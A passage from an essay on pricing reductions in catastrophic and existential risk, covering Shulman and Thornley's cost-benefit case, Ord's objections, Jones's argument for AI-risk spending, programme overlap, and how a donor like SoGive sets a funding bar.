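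They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one at about 17% over a century and 1.85% over the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and claim, without deriving the figure, that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

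Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays the full cost upfront and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test. About $510 billion of that benefit goes to people already alive.

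The price comes to $40 billion per basis point of catastrophic risk, 400 times what Zhang was comfortable paying per basis point of existential risk. Reducing existential risk by a basis point would cost even more, because humanity might recover from many such catastrophes. A government that compares the project with road safety should accept this price, but a donor should reject it if cheaper projects are available.

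Ord objected that the whole package might pass a cost-benefit test even if parts of it fail. Suppose the first $200 billion buys 8 of the 10 basis points and the other $200 billion buys 2. Each basis point is worth about $65 billion to the government, so the first half returns $517 billion and the second only $129 billion. The government should pay for only the first half. Ord also thought that officials would be reluctant to spend so much based on such a speculative estimate.

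Thornley replied that nearly all of his and Shulman's assumptions were unfavourable to their case. They had rounded the cost up from $319.6 billion, used the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate, and left out smaller disasters. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, an $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate, the package returns about 20 times its cost. Even the second half in the example above would then return about eight times its cost. This is a good answer if the reduction is 0.5 points, but that figure is no better supported than 0.1.

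The calculation also works best for a large, rich country. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and Ord thought its government valued a life at about a fifth as much, so the same package would be worth a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. Thornley suggested that countries could share the cost. Ord agreed that they should try, but said such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) argues for spending even more. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. He concludes that in most of the scenarios he considers, it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations. With his central inputs, the figure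 is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

Those inputs don't seem to support such a large sum. He assumes that spending a whole year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove 25 basis points of risk. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which do more than the average, would return less than half of what they cost. The model appears to compare the value of a whole remaining life with one year of spending, although the programme lasts ten. His general point could still be right, but only if money reduces the risk much more effectively than he assumes. He values lives in much the same way as Shulman and Thornley, and disagrees with them mostly about the cost of reducing risk, which is over $1 trillion per basis point on his inputs and $40 billion on theirs.

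A fixed price also doesn't account for overlap between programmes. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity. The total risk is 1%, or 100 basis points. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either programme alone removes 50 basis points, but whichever comes second removes only 25. If each costs $1 billion, the price of early detection doubles from $20 million to $40 million per basis point once the government has made its laboratories safer.

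*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* describes how a private donor could choose between projects without estimating a price for each, if governments already spent well on near-term safety. A government that cares only about the near term should spend until its last dollar saves as many lives from floods as from pandemics. A donor who cares about the long term could then no longer save more present lives per dollar by choosing one danger over another, and should choose whichever danger does the most long-run damage for each life it takes now. But Shulman and Thornley think governments are far from spending that well, so a donor still has to find out which projects are cheap.

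### Why not just rank the projects?

The commenter told SoGive to rank projects and fund them from the top until the money ran out. This implies that a funder needs no price at all, which is right if every project applies on the same day. The funder's bar is then the price of the last project it funded, which it can work out afterwards.

SoGive replies that a bar helps a funder decide when to save money for later. This matters because projects arrive one at a time. A funder who only ranked January's applications would spend everything in January, even if a much cheaper project was likely to come along in December.

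The commenter suggested funding a certain share of projects in the first year and using the results to set the bar for the next. This seems better than taking the median of eight guesses, because the bar would reflect the projects available to fund. But it requires cost-effectiveness estimates for real projects, and SoGive found that most longtermist projects do not publish any.

Another advantage of ranking is that some errors cancel out. If an evaluator thinks the risk from AI is three times as high as it really is, every AI safety project will seem to cost a third of what it really does per basis point, but the order among them may still be correct. With a fixed bar of $100 million, the same evaluator would approve projects that really cost $300 million. The error does not cancel when AI projects compete with respirators, so a funder who supports both would still have to decide how large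 each risk is.
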